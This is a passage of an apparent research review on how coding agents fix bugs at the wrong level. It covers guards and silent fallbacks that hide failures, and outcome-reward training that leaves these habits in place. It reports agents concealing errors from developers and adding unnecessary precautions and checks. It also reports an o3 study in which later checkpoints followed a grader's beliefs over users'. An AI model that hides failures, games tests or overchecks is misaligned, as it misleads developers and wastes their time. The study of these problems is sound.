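Agents also choose the wrong place to repair ordinary, non-security bugs. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Fifty-five of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Twelve of these required changing at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take an hour or less.

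Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the best agents' patches for these 12 tasks with the developers' fixes. The agents found the right file every time and edited it in 10 of the 12 tasks. They still failed, in 10 cases because they made the repair at the wrong level of the program or misjudged its scope. In the other two cases, one agent abandoned a correct fix and another got the commands for the typesetting language TeX wrong.

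Task matplotlib-23476 is an example of this problem. Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens and keeps the original value in a separate attribute. When a program saved a figure with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects, Matplotlib stored the doubled value. Loading the figure doubled it again, so a resolution of 200 became 400, then 800. The developers fixed this with three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent worked for 61 steps, opened the right file and understood the doubling, but then edited four files in the display code to try to prevent it. The display code was correct. The fix belonged in the function that saves figures, which broke the rule that a saved figure must carry its original resolution.

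Some of the other cases are less clear. Mehtiyev and Assunção's labels for about six of the ten describe a repair made at the wrong point in a chain, such as in the code that uses a value instead of the code that produces it. Labels such as "wrong control flow" are looser. Selecting tasks that every agent failed also tends to select tasks with demanding tests. These 12 tasks averaged 2.4 tests that the patch had to turn from failing to passing, compared with 1.2 for similarly small tasks that every agent solved. Some of the tests may be too strict, since Jiang, Huang and colleagues found that the benchmark sometimes rejects correct patches.

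The agents in this study also predate the current models. Some used models as old as GPT-4, and the best, with Claude Opus 4.5, solved 79.2% of the tasks. *Apodex 1.1* lists a score of 92.2% for Claude Opus 5, which would leave only 39 tasks unsolved. That model must therefore have solved at least 16 of the 55 tasks that all 19 agents failed, possibly including some of the 12 small ones. PatchBench tested newer models, so it is better evidence that the problem persists.

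Jiang, Huang and colleagues' results fit the pattern of agents finding the right file but making the wrong fix. In the 243 failures they studied, agents went wrong least often in locating the fault and most often in choosing and working out a repair. This seems to conflict with PatchBench, where agents often patched a function far from the cause. Task selection probably explains much of the difference, because PatchBench includes only bugs whose location the stack trace does not reveal. Finding the right file is also easier than deciding which function in it, or which connected file, should change.

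Investigating more before the first edit might help with that decision. Among the 19 agents, those that waited longer before editing solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68). But stronger models may both wait longer and solve more, so the correlation doesn't show that a given agent would improve if it waited. Experiments that change what an agent sees or how it works are better evidence. Those below mostly measure success by the benchmark's tests, so they show only indirectly whether agents repaired the cause.

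### Showing the agent what happened at run time

*DAIRA* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a tool for observing a program as it runs. The agent writes a script that reproduces the bug, and the tool records the function calls, return values and exceptions in the part of the code the agent selects. A language model then condenses the record into a report with a tree of the calls, the role of each important function and a short summary. The agent reads the report before it writes a patch.

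They illustrate the benefit with a bug in SymPy, the algebra library. Adding matrices should always give a matrix, even if every entry is zero. In some calculations with block matrices (matrices made of smaller matrices), SymPy returned the plain number 0 instead. The number has no rows or columns, so later code that needed them crashed in `blockmatrix.py`. The ordinary agent, SWE-agent, patched that file to turn each stray 0 back into a zero matrix. With DAIRA, the agent ran three traces. The first showed a zero matrix turning into a number partway through the calculation. The second showed that the number came from the routine that adds matrices, and the third showed how that routine built its result. The agent then fixed the routine, in `matadd.py`, to return a zero matrix. Unlike SWE-agent's patch, this repair also covers code outside `blockmatrix.py` that adds matrices.

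On SWE-bench Verified, DAIRA raised the share of tasks solved from 65.4% to 74.2% with DeepSeek V3.2 and from 73.6% to 79.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. A weaker model, Qwen-3-Coder Flash, barely improved. The summary was essential, since DeepSeek solved only 65.8% when it received the raw record instead, almost the same as with no tracing. With DAIRA's working instructions but no tracing tool, DeepSeek solved 68.2%, so about a third of its gain came from a more disciplined way of working.

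The reports helped the agent do more than find the right file. On tasks where DAIRA and SWE-agent edited the same files, DeepSeek solved 79.1% with DAIRA and 73.2% without it.

### Cause chains

Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, give the agent a diagnosis before it starts. Their tool, FORECAST, runs a failing test along with passing tests that use some of the same code. It records features of each run, such as which conditions were true, how values compared, where data went and which functions called which. It then looks for features that separate the failing runs from the passing ones, and scores each with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

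```
score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))
```

TP and FN count the observations from failing runs with and without the feature, and FP and TN do the same for passing runs. A score of 1 means the feature appeared in every failing observation and no passing one. A feature that appeared in both of two failing observations and in one of eight passing ones would score 14/√336, or about 0.76. FORECAST normally discards features that score below 0.6, keeps at most ten, and lists them in the order they occurred. It adds this list, the cause chain, to the bug report.

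One of their examples is a calculator whose subtraction routine adds, so that 2 − 3 gives 5. One of the four entries in the chain for this bug is that the failing run evaluated a subtraction inside a multiplication, which no passing run did. The chain leads the agent to the subtraction routine but doesn't include the faulty line, because a passing test runs that line too. The test calculates 1 − 0, which happens to give the right answer even when the routine adds.

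Smytzek and colleagues tested five agents on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents solved an average of 48.5% of the tasks without the chain and 70.9% with it. With the open-weight model Qwen3.5, the average rose from 31.2% to 56.1%. Every agent solved more tasks with the chain, whichever model it used.

The chain apparently helps by describing, in order, how the failing run departed from normal behaviour. The results mostly rule out that it helps by telling the agent where the bug is. In 134 of the 300 tasks, the chain named no file that the developers had changed, but the gain with Haiku was still 20.7 points, compared with 23.7 in the rest. The researchers also gave altered chains to two agents using Qwen3.5. A list of only the locations kept 9% to 12% of the gain, the full entries in random order kept about 40%, and a chain from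 a different bug in the same project gave no benefit. The agent still has to work out the cause, because FORECAST doesn't test whether one entry in the chain produced the next.

The size of the gain should be treated with some caution because FORECAST needs a failing test, and this experiment used the benchmark's own tests, which three of the five agents could not otherwise see. Some of the benefit therefore came from information about the tests later used to judge the patch. When one of these agents, mini-SWE-agent, received the tests and their output instead of the chain, it got 40% of the benefit. But another agent, RepairAgent, could already run those tests, and the chain still raised its score with Haiku from 44.3% to 89.3%. The chain therefore helps even when an agent has the tests, but an agent that has only a user's description of a bug would first need to write a good failing test.

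The choice of test also affects what the chain can include. In the ledger example, a test that runs the import job and then opens the page could produce a chain that includes the job, but a test that starts from an account with a wrong balance could not, because it never runs the job.

### Telling the agent to find the cause first

Writing a prompt takes much less work than building a tracing tool. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt that prohibits any edit until the agent can name the cause and explain how it leads to the symptom. The agent must also reproduce the failure, trace the bad state back to the line where it first appears, and predict which inputs will fail before it edits the code. The prompt also prohibits catching and ignoring exceptions, substituting default values to hide a bad result, and writing a special case for the reported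 example.

Their results don't show how well the root-cause prompt works on its own. It was one of eight prompts they tried on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model, and they report only that for 305 of the 500 tasks, at least one of the eight runs succeeded. A user could expect to solve fewer in practice, since picking the successful run for each task requires knowing the results of the hidden tests.

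They did test a related prompt that applies the same scrutiny after the patch is written. Under this prompt, the agent must assume that its patch is wrong, check whether each edit removes the cause or only masks a symptom, and reject symptom fixes. With up to three rounds of this review, the agent solved 184 tasks, compared with 189 for a single attempt without review, and used more than four times as many steps. It changed no code in 78% to 85% of the reviews. The instruction made no useful difference for this model, though a stronger one might review its work better.

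Mohsin and colleagues had more success with a procedure that runs code. The agent writes a test meant to reproduce the bug, and the system runs it with and without the patch. If the test passes both times, it didn't exercise the fault, so the system gives the patch no credit and tries another location. Together with a search over several locations and kinds of repair, this solved 52.8% of the tasks. Generating eight patches and selecting one solved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps. Without the run on the unpatched code, the procedure solved only 47.4%, so most of its advantage came from that check.

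The comparison shows whether a patch changed the behaviour the agent chose to test, so it helps discard patches that do nothing. It can't distinguish a repair of the cause from a repair of the symptom if the test only detects the symptom. The mruby type check would pass because the reported input crashes the program only without the check.

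## Guards, caught exceptions and silent fallbacks

In the mruby case, the agent added its type check after a crash. Agents also write guards, catches and fallbacks when nothing has gone wrong, while building a feature or making a small edit. Such code does almost nothing while the program's invariants hold, but when somebody later breaks one, it affects whether anyone finds out and how much they learn about the cause.

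### What four common patterns do to an error

Suppose the ledger program also pays interest. By design, callers always pass a real account, and every kind of account has a rate. The version below adds protection anyway, along with a second source of rates in case the first is unavailable:

```python
def load_rates():
    try:
        return fetch_rates()
    except ConnectionError:              # second path
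        return read_rates("old_rates.json")

def add_interest(account, rates):
    if account is None:                  # null check
        return
    rate = rates.get(account.kind, 0)    # default value
    try:
        post_entry(account, account.balance * rate)
    except Exception:                    # broad catch
        log.warning("interest not posted")
```

| Pattern | If the failure occurs without it | If the failure occurs with it |
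|---|---|---|
| Null check | Python raises an `AttributeError`, with a stack trace that leads back to the caller | The function returns, and nobody gets an error |
| Default value | A plain lookup raises a `KeyError` that names the kind of account with no rate | The account earns 0%, just like an account whose real rate is 0% |
| Broad catch | The exception stops the interest run and shows its type, message and trace | A log line says that something failed, and the run continues |
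| Second path | A `ConnectionError` shows that the rates did not arrive | The caller gets rates of unknown age and cannot tell where they came from |

The broad catch can also let damage spread, because `post_entry()` updates the entries before the balance. Suppose an import job reads amounts from a file and passes the text `"50"` instead of the number 50. The function appends the text to the list of entries, then raises a `TypeError` because Python cannot add text to a number, so the balance stays unchanged. Uncaught, the error would stop the job at the first damaged account, but a job that catches every exception continues and damages the rest.

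A narrower catch would list only the failures the code can handle. Retrying may fix a dropped connection, but it won't supply a rate that nobody has set. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues examined the commits that followed agents' first submissions and found fixes to the handling of critical errors. They concluded that agents often write optimistic error handling, which does not distinguish failures a program can recover from from those it can't.

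### Reports from programmers

Goedecke, in *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, gives an example of the second path. He had an agent build a system that groups wiki pages by topic using the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding clusters in a network. He reports that agents given such a task usually add a simpler method in case the first one fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. The developer may then not know which method produced the groups on the screen, and a benchmark may measure the fallback instead of the intended method. This does the most harm in prototypes, which are built to test whether an idea works and whose code few people read line by line.

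Columbia DAPLab, a research group that built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, describes a journal app that was supposed to summarise each entry with a language model. The agent had used a placeholder for the access key instead of asking for a real one, so the call failed and the user saw a default sentence that began "Today was a good day". In another example, the app caught the error and logged it in the developer console, while the screen kept showing "Generating…". The people who use these tools often don't read code and would have no reason to open the console.

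The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) made the same complaint in a post on X, writing that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely. He and Goedecke both suspect that reinforcement learning causes this, perhaps because code that runs to the end is more likely to earn a reward.

Sometimes an agent works around an invariant it must have known about. In an online discussion, one programmer described asking an agent to maintain a data structure so that the program could avoid a slow loop. The agent did so, but in the same change it added the slow loop to the code that reads the structure, in case it had maintained the structure incorrectly. With that fallback, a bug in the maintenance code might show up only as a slower program. The programmer reports seeing such code almost every week, but one person's experience doesn't show how common it is.

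### Counting code that hides failures

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, tried to measure how common such code is. His scanner looks for patterns that conceal a failure, such as a handler that discards an exception, or a function that returns "ok" even when it could not save the data. He ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It reported 0.435 serious findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, a ratio of 1.8. The AI group had the higher rate in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript.

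The size of the difference is much less certain. In an earlier pilot with 600 files, the ratio was 1.32 overall and 3.18 in JavaScript. The human files in that pilot came from repositories with no commits after 2021, while the AI files came from agents' recent pull requests, so the two sets differed in age as well as authorship. The scanner also can't detect whether a fallback suits its context, and Parris notes that some of the code it flags is intentional.

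Parris also had a language model look for the same patterns, and it reported only one finding for every 44 from the scanner. He concludes that the model overlooks failure-hiding code for the same reason that models write it. But a scanner that flags a lot of harmless code would produce the same gap, so the ratio alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Guards against failures that cannot occur

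Whether a guard is unnecessary depends on facts about the project. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that changes one such fact at a time. They started from 18,922 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Models picked out possible cases of excessive caution, and two experts agreed on 5,574 in which the agent had taken precautions that the available evidence made unnecessary. The researchers sorted these into 44 recurring situations.

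They then wrote 200 pairs of tasks for 50 open-source repositories in Python and Go. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one fact, which makes a precaution unnecessary in one of them and leaves it open in the other. The fact is always a statement about the world, such as "this is the final version", and never an order such as "do not add checks". The pairs fall into four groups of 50, named after standard responses to risk:

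- **Avoidance:** the repository shows that the failure cannot occur.
- **Transfer:** somebody or something else already handles the risk, such as a server that runs the full test suite on every change.
- **Mitigation:** the user has said how much checking to do.
- **Acceptance:** the user has decided to live with the risk.

In the last three groups, the unnecessary work is mostly extra test runs, backup files, requests for confirmation and edits nobody asked for. Extra test runs and backups take time but don't change what the program does when an invariant breaks. Only the avoidance group mainly concerns guards and fallbacks written into code.

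One avoidance task asks the agent to update two expressions that count the 1s in the binary form of a number. The old expression, `bin(x).count("1")`, works in every supported version of Python, and its replacement, `int.bit_count()`, needs version 3.10 or later. The repository declares that it requires 3.10 or later, so a plain replacement is enough. A cautious agent might still write:

```python
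n = x.bit_count() if hasattr(x, "bit_count") else bin(x).count("1")
```

The second branch can never run in this repository. In the paired task, the repository also has a note that another tool copies these files and still uses Python 3.8, so the same line is a sensible guard.

Luo and colleagues ran eight models three times on all 400 tasks, for 9,600 runs. Tests checked whether the agent had completed the task, and a language model judged whether it had taken the precaution that the fact ruled out. The judge agreed with human experts on 96.5% of 200 runs it had not seen before. The judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the eight models tested, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 rejudge 3,200 runs. No agent's rate of taking the precaution changed by more than 2.5 percentage points.

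| Model | Tasks completed | Unnecessary work, all groups | Unnecessary work, avoidance | Reduction due to the fact, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 58.7% | 48.7% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.4% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 11.2% | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.3% | 17.7% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6% | 21.0% | 28.0% | 31.2% |
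| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | 18.2% | 26.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8% | 19.2% | 30.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 25.5% | 42.7% | 12.1% |

The two middle columns give the share of runs with unnecessary work when the deciding fact was present. The last column compares the avoidance rate with the rate for the paired tasks, where the fact was missing or reversed. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex, so differences between the two families may come partly from the software around the model.

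Models that completed more tasks tended to do more unnecessary work (rank correlation 0.55), but with eight models this could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Tests would rarely have revealed the unnecessary work, because 92.7% of the runs that contained it still completed the task.

On average, agents took the unnecessary precaution in 30.2% of avoidance runs, compared with 39.2% when the fact that ruled out the failure was absent. So proof that the failure could not happen removed less than a quarter of the precautions, and it made no difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. Limits set by the user had a far larger effect, lowering the rate in the mitigation group from 78.5% to 26.4%.

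Part of that contrast may come from where agents had to look for the fact. It is in the user's instruction in the mitigation and acceptance groups, but mostly in the repository in the avoidance and transfer groups, where agents responded least. Luo and colleagues had experts confirm that an agent would come across the fact while doing the task, but an agent can open a file without connecting a version number in it to the line it is editing. Tacit invariants are presumably even harder to connect to an edit.

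The 30.2% covers more than needless guards. Of the 50 avoidance pairs, 11 concern null, type or range checks on values an internal invariant already covers. Another 22 concern broad catches and silent defaults for data the program produces, locks where only one process writes, fallbacks for versions the project doesn't support, and repeated checks of something a type or schema guarantees. Seven concern retries, checkpoints or configuration options for throwaway work. The remaining 10 concern backups and integrity checks for files the agent could easily recover. The published results don't break the rate down by situation.

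The avoidance rate doesn't distinguish guards that raise an error from guards that hide one. An assertion that a value is never null would count as unnecessary if the repository already guarantees this, even though it follows Sutter and Shore's advice to fail fast. A high avoidance rate therefore shows that an agent adds a lot of protection, but not how much of it would hide a fault.

Developers disliked unnecessary precautions even in runs that completed the task. Luo and colleagues asked 20 experienced developers to rate their satisfaction with 800 successful runs on a five-point scale, without telling them which model had done the work or what the judge had decided. Runs with unnecessary precautions scored 2.58 on average and the others 3.85, a gap of 1.27 points. The developers would have accepted 38% of the runs with unnecessary precautions without changes, compared with 78% of the others.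 For avoidance tasks alone, the satisfaction gap was 1.10 points, the smallest of the four groups, and the acceptance rates were 45% and 78%. The ratings covered running time and the corrections needed as well as maintainability, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of extra code.

### Six fallbacks can give 64 paths

Each fallback gives a program two ways to continue. If any combination of fallbacks can be needed in the same run, *n* of them give 2ⁿ paths, so six give 64. In a series of checks that each stop the program on failure, each check adds only one path. Six such checks give seven paths, because a run either passes all six or stops at the first one that fails.

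The 2ⁿ figure is an upper limit. The interest code above has four contingencies but 10 paths instead of 16, because a missing account ends the function before it reaches the later ones.

Tests usually cover few of these paths. An ordinary test follows the path where nothing fails. If a programmer adds one test for each of six independent fallbacks, the tests cover 7 of the 64 paths, and the other 57 each use at least two fallbacks. Line coverage won't reveal the gap, because one test where everything succeeds and one where everything fails could execute every line while covering only two paths.

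The interest code shows how two fallbacks can combine badly. Suppose the bank introduces a new kind of savings account, and the rates service then goes down for a night. The program loads the old file, which is a reasonable substitute for the accounts it lists but has no rate for the new one. The default turns the missing rate into 0%, so the new customers earn no interest and the program reports no error. If the lookup had raised an error, somebody would have noticed the same night. Whoever investigates the complaints has to work out which path the program took, weeks after the connection has recovered.

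### Error handling that no test runs

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured how much agent-written code is run by tests. They ran the test suites for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones, and grouped the agents' added lines by type. The tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 Python lines in try-and-catch constructs, and 86.0% of only 43 such lines in Java.

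The Python result partly reflects thin testing in general, since tests missed about 65% of all added Python lines in the same analysis. In Java, tests missed about 28% of all added lines, so error handling stands out much more, although the sample is small. Statements that raise an error were untested almost as often, at 82.3% in Python and 67.5% in Java. Among the common types of Python line, only `continue` statements, which skip to the next round of a loop, were untested at a clearly higher rate, 90.2%.

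In the wider set of 4,387 pull requests that changed program code, Dipongkor and colleagues found that about half included no changes to tests. Where agents did change tests in Python pull requests, the changes increased coverage of the added lines beyond what the project's existing tests provided in only 22.5% of cases.

The study shows that many of the catches and fallbacks agents write reach users without ever having run. It has no human comparison, so it doesn't show that agents test error handling less than people do.

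### Swallowed errors in one production system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes what happened to errors in a personal assistant that Wu built with Claude as a coding agent. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, which used language models to write digests and send them to Wu. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated checks reported no problem. One person's system can't show how common such failures are elsewhere, but Wu traced each incident in enough detail to show how the error information disappeared.

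In one incident, an automated tool added a line to eight job scripts to read a setting but did not add the import the line needed. All eight scripts raised a `NameError`, Python's error for an undefined name, but a guard around the new code caught it and skipped the validation step the change was meant to add. Every test and syntax check passed. Without the guard, the first script to run would have stopped with a message naming the missing import.

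In another case, the evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". After repeated failures from its main model provider, the system had switched to a second one, but the daytime jobs had already used up that provider's free daily allowance. The second provider's reply contained the reason for the failure. One program wrapped the reply in a general 502 error, the next didn't read the body of that error, and a third kept only the code and its standard label. Each step was reasonable on its own, but the alert Wu received contained nothing to act on. Including the original error in each new one would have preserved the cause.

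A third failure did leave a clear message. A function looked for a configuration file in three places, but the deployment process had put it somewhere else. The function logged the problem and fell back to a mode without filtering. Nobody read the log message for five days. The function's tests had passed because their sample files were arranged using the same wrong assumption about the file's location.

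Wu reports that people found about 70% of the failures by reading the system's output and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. Tests found almost none because Wu included only silent failures, which excludes any fault that a test caught.

Wu also concludes that every incident came from a combination of simple parts that nobody had thought to test together. Wu operated the system and nobody independently reviewed this conclusion, but it is consistent with how quickly the number of possible paths grows as parts are combined. Some of the guards Wu added in response caused new incidents. One of them, meant to keep the job schedule in line with its written definition, created duplicate entries three times. Wu then adopted a rule that anyone who wants to add a protective mechanism must first try to remove an equivalent one.

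## Why rewarding passing tests does not teach agents to keep invariants

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm adjusts it so that the actions from better-scoring attempts become more likely. For coding tasks, the score is often an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result:

```
R = 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0
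```

In the ledger example, changes (a), (b) and (c) all make the test pass, so each earns a reward of 1. The reward is the same whether a change restores the invariant, as (a) does, or hides the fault, as (c) does, so training on it does not favor (a).

Equal rewards can still strengthen an existing habit. Suppose a model writes (c) in 50% of its attempts, (a) in 30%, and a patch that fails the test in 20%. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.8. In the simplest form of training, each option has its own weight, which changes in proportion to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The weight of (c) then rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and that of (a) by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the workaround, which was already more common than the repair, becomes even more common relative to it. Real models share their parameters across all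 actions, so this is only a rough guide.

The two kinds of patch may also differ in how often they pass. Restoring an invariant can mean editing several files, any of which the agent might break. If 90% of workarounds pass but only 70% of restoring patches do, training favours the workaround. Adding a test that imports 50 and then pays 80 would make training favour the restoring patch instead, because (b) and (c) would fail it. How much the equal-reward problem matters therefore depends on how often the tests can distinguish the two kinds of patch. If PatchBench had tested only for the original crash, well over a third of the Codex agent's attempts would have earned full reward for a faulty repair.

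### Silent forks

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, state the argument formally. Their team overlaps with ParanoiaEval's, and their subject is over-defense, meaning precautions beyond what a task requires. They treat a run as a series of turns. At each turn the agent is in a state *s*, which is everything it has seen and done so far, and takes an action *a*, such as running a command or submitting its work. A silent fork is a turn that meets two conditions:

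- Every action the model might take leads to the same chance of success, *c*.
- At least one of those actions is proportionate and at least one is not.

A proportionate action avoids unnecessary precautions without skipping required checks. For example, once the requested test has passed, an agent can submit its work or run the test again. Both choices succeed because the grader inspects only the repository's final state, which neither choice changes.

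Proposition 1 of the paper is that an outcome reward gives no training signal at a silent fork. The policy gradient is the change in the model's parameters that raises the expected reward fastest, and the state *s* contributes this sum to it:

```
sum over all actions a of  ∇π(a|s) × Q(s,a)
```

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action *a*, ∇π(a|s) is how that probability changes with the parameters, and Q(s,a) is the expected reward after the action. The proof has four steps:

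1. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so Q(s,a) is simply the chance of success after *a*.
2. At a silent fork that chance is *c* for every action, so the sum equals *c* times the sum of ∇π(a|s).
3. The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. If some rise, the others must fall by the same total, so the changes add up to 0.
4. The contribution is therefore *c* × 0 = 0.

More refined methods credit each step with how much it raised the chance of success. They have the same problem, because the chance is *c* both before and after the step.

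The result holds on average over many runs. A single batch can, by chance, push the model towards restoring the invariant or towards working around it. Training on other turns can also change which it does, because the model uses the same parameters on every turn.

The proof doesn't depend on what the actions are. If we replace "proportionate" with "restores the invariant", the choice between (a), (b) and (c) is a silent fork whenever all three are equally likely to pass. But equal likelihood is a stronger assumption for patches than for checks. At 316 of the 317 forks that Luo and colleagues collected, neither choice changed the repository, so the outcome could hardly differ. Different patches produce different programs, which are equally likely to pass only if the tests don't detect the difference.

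### Penalising the whole run

Luo and colleagues show why rewarding a run only if it succeeds and a checker finds every action proportionate may teach an agent little under GRPO. This common training algorithm attempts each task several times and learns only from differences in reward among those attempts.

Suppose a successful run passes *m* silent forks and the model acts proportionately at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a run earns the reward is then ρ = pᵐ. Proposition 2 gives the chance that a group of *G* runs contains any difference in reward:

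```
1 − (1 − ρ)^G − ρ^G
```

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every run earns 0 and that every run earns 1. With p = 0.6 and groups of 8 runs, the signal disappears quickly as runs get longer:

| Silent forks in a run | Runs that earn the reward | Groups with any signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 5% |

The formula treats an agent's choices at different forks as independent, but an agent that reruns a test at one fork is probably more likely to do so at the next, which would make fully proportionate runs more common than the formula implies. Still, the problem appeared when the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, with this reward. On tasks whose instructions left the amount of checking open, all the runs earned the same reward in 71% of groups. In 56% of groups, no run was proportionate from start to finish. The share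 of groups with no such run was 26% when the typical run had at most four commands and 74% when it had five to eight. After 12 rounds of training, the model's excess checking had not fallen.

### Training at the fork

Luo and colleagues' own method, ForkDPO, trains the model on the turn where it first takes an unnecessary precaution. The checker replays a successful run to find this turn, or fork, and the model makes up to 12 new attempts at it. The first attempt that does exactly what the task still requires is paired with the original action. The new attempts included an acceptable action at 264 of the 317 forks. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard training method, then makes the acceptable action more likely relative to the original. The researchers also included pairs that favour running a required check over submitting without it.

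The tasks were simple, such as running a named test and reporting the result, or adding an entry to a list and then running a test. On 48 tasks from four repositories that the training had not used, ForkDPO lowered the share of runs with excess checking from 70.3% to 58.9% when the instructions did not say how much to check. Training on the same number of pairs at randomly chosen turns lowered it only to 67.7%. ForkDPO also cut the median run time from 143 to 90 seconds.

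The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 3.6 to 19.8 points, and the starting rate is also in doubt. The separate GRPO experiment, with half as many runs, measured the model's rate before training at 59.4%, almost as low as ForkDPO's final rate.

The standard for excess is also debatable. About three-quarters of the original excess came from running the full test suite, and ForkDPO barely changed this (53.6% of runs before and 52.6% after). But in more than half of the test tasks, the open-ended instruction was only a question about whether the tests passed now, with no test named. Someone could reasonably read that as a request to run them all. The same objection applies to the high rates for leading models, which ranged from 64.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 97.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ForkDPO mainly reduced repeated runs and extra checks, which are more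 clearly unnecessary. The share of runs with only these forms of excess fell from 16.7% to 6.3%.

ForkDPO measured surplus testing and checking, so applying its results to guards in code is an inference. It examined guards only in a small set of tasks, such as deleting a file or adding an optional parameter, where the correct edit needed none. The original model added no guards in these tasks, so training had none to reduce. In an earlier trial that used only the pairs that discourage excess, the model began to skip required checks, and two of its runs on these tasks added guards. Two runs are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that surplus tests and surplus guards have the same cause.

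### Where the guards come from

Equal rewards can explain why training doesn't remove guards, but not why agents write them in the first place. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true.

Karpathy's suspicion of reinforcement learning is only an opinion. In his October 2025 post, he jokingly asked readers to sign a petition for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions", but also wrote that he did not know what the labs were doing.

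In an interview that month, Karpathy suggested a different cause. He had been writing an unusual codebase, and models kept adding try-catch statements to it. *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits* quotes him as saying, "I have a bunch of assumptions in my code, and it's okay." Those assumptions were unwritten invariants. In another passage, quoted by Willison (2025), he says the models misunderstood his code because they had "too much memory" of the typical ways of doing things on the internet. On this view, adding guards is a habit the models learned from ordinary code, much of which has good reason to contain them. Reinforcement learning with equal rewards would then leave the habit in place or strengthen it.

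Some graders may also prefer code that looks robust. Developers sometimes use language models to score code, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that silently discarded every error in its parsing code. The model judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive, while a human expert gave it 1. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tong and Zhang that a model evaluator demanded unnecessary error handling. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), superficial differences between equivalent programs swayed every judge tested, in all five programming languages. Training on scores like these could reward change (c) more than change (a), but these papers do not show that the graders major developers use in training prefer code that looks robust.

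This explanation also requires training to make models respond to what graders prefer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on synthetic documents stating that the grader prefers code that catches exceptions and returns a fallback, while users prefer code that fails fast. They trained a second copy on documents stating the reverse. If the first copy writes code that catches exceptions and returns a fallback more often than the second, the model is following the grader and not the users. They repeated the test with other authorities in place of users, including OpenAI's leadership, and with two more style choices, quotation marks and ways of building lists.

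Later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more strongly, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and all three style choices. This shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's coding style more sensitive to its beliefs about graders. The study doesn't show that real graders taught o3 to write guards, because the preferences were fictional and the main result combines the three choices.

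A third explanation is that agents see too little of the repository. An agent that has read only `add_interest()` can't tell that every caller passes a real account, so a null check is a reasonable precaution. But in ParanoiaEval, most such precautions remained even when the repository ruled out the failure. Missing information therefore seems to be only part of the cause, unless agents often overlooked the evidence.

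### Guards as a hedge

Guards may also be a rational hedge. Suppose an agent thinks an invariant holds with probability *p*. If the invariant fails and there is no guard, the agent loses *L*. Writing a guard costs *c* and prevents that loss, so it is worthwhile for the agent when:

```
(1 − p) × L > c
```

The owner of the code has a further cost. A silent guard leaves the fault in place, and the owner pays *M* when its effects surface later. The owner therefore wants the guard only when:

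```
(1 − p) × (L − M) > c
```

Let p = 0.95, L = 10, c = 0.1 and M = 12. The guard saves the agent an expected 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, well above c. For the owner, the expected benefit is 0.05 × (10 − 12) = −0.1, so the guard would do harm even if c were 0. The agent therefore adds a guard the owner doesn't want, even though they agree on how likely the invariant is to fail.

With these numbers, the owner would accept a silent guard if the harm from the hidden fault were less than 8. A guard that raises an alert would bring *M* close to zero, and both would then want it, since they disagree only about hiding the fault.

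An outcome reward covers only the agent's side of this calculation. *L* is the reward lost if a crash makes a test fail, *c* is the effort of writing a few more lines, and *M* is missing because training ends before the hidden fault causes trouble. If guards make code even slightly more likely to pass, the fork is no longer silent and training favours them, which is one way Karpathy's suspicion could be right. Luo and colleagues found that surplus checks made little difference to success during GRPO training (97.8% of runs with them passed, compared with 96.5% of the rest). A guard could have a larger effect because it changes the program itself.

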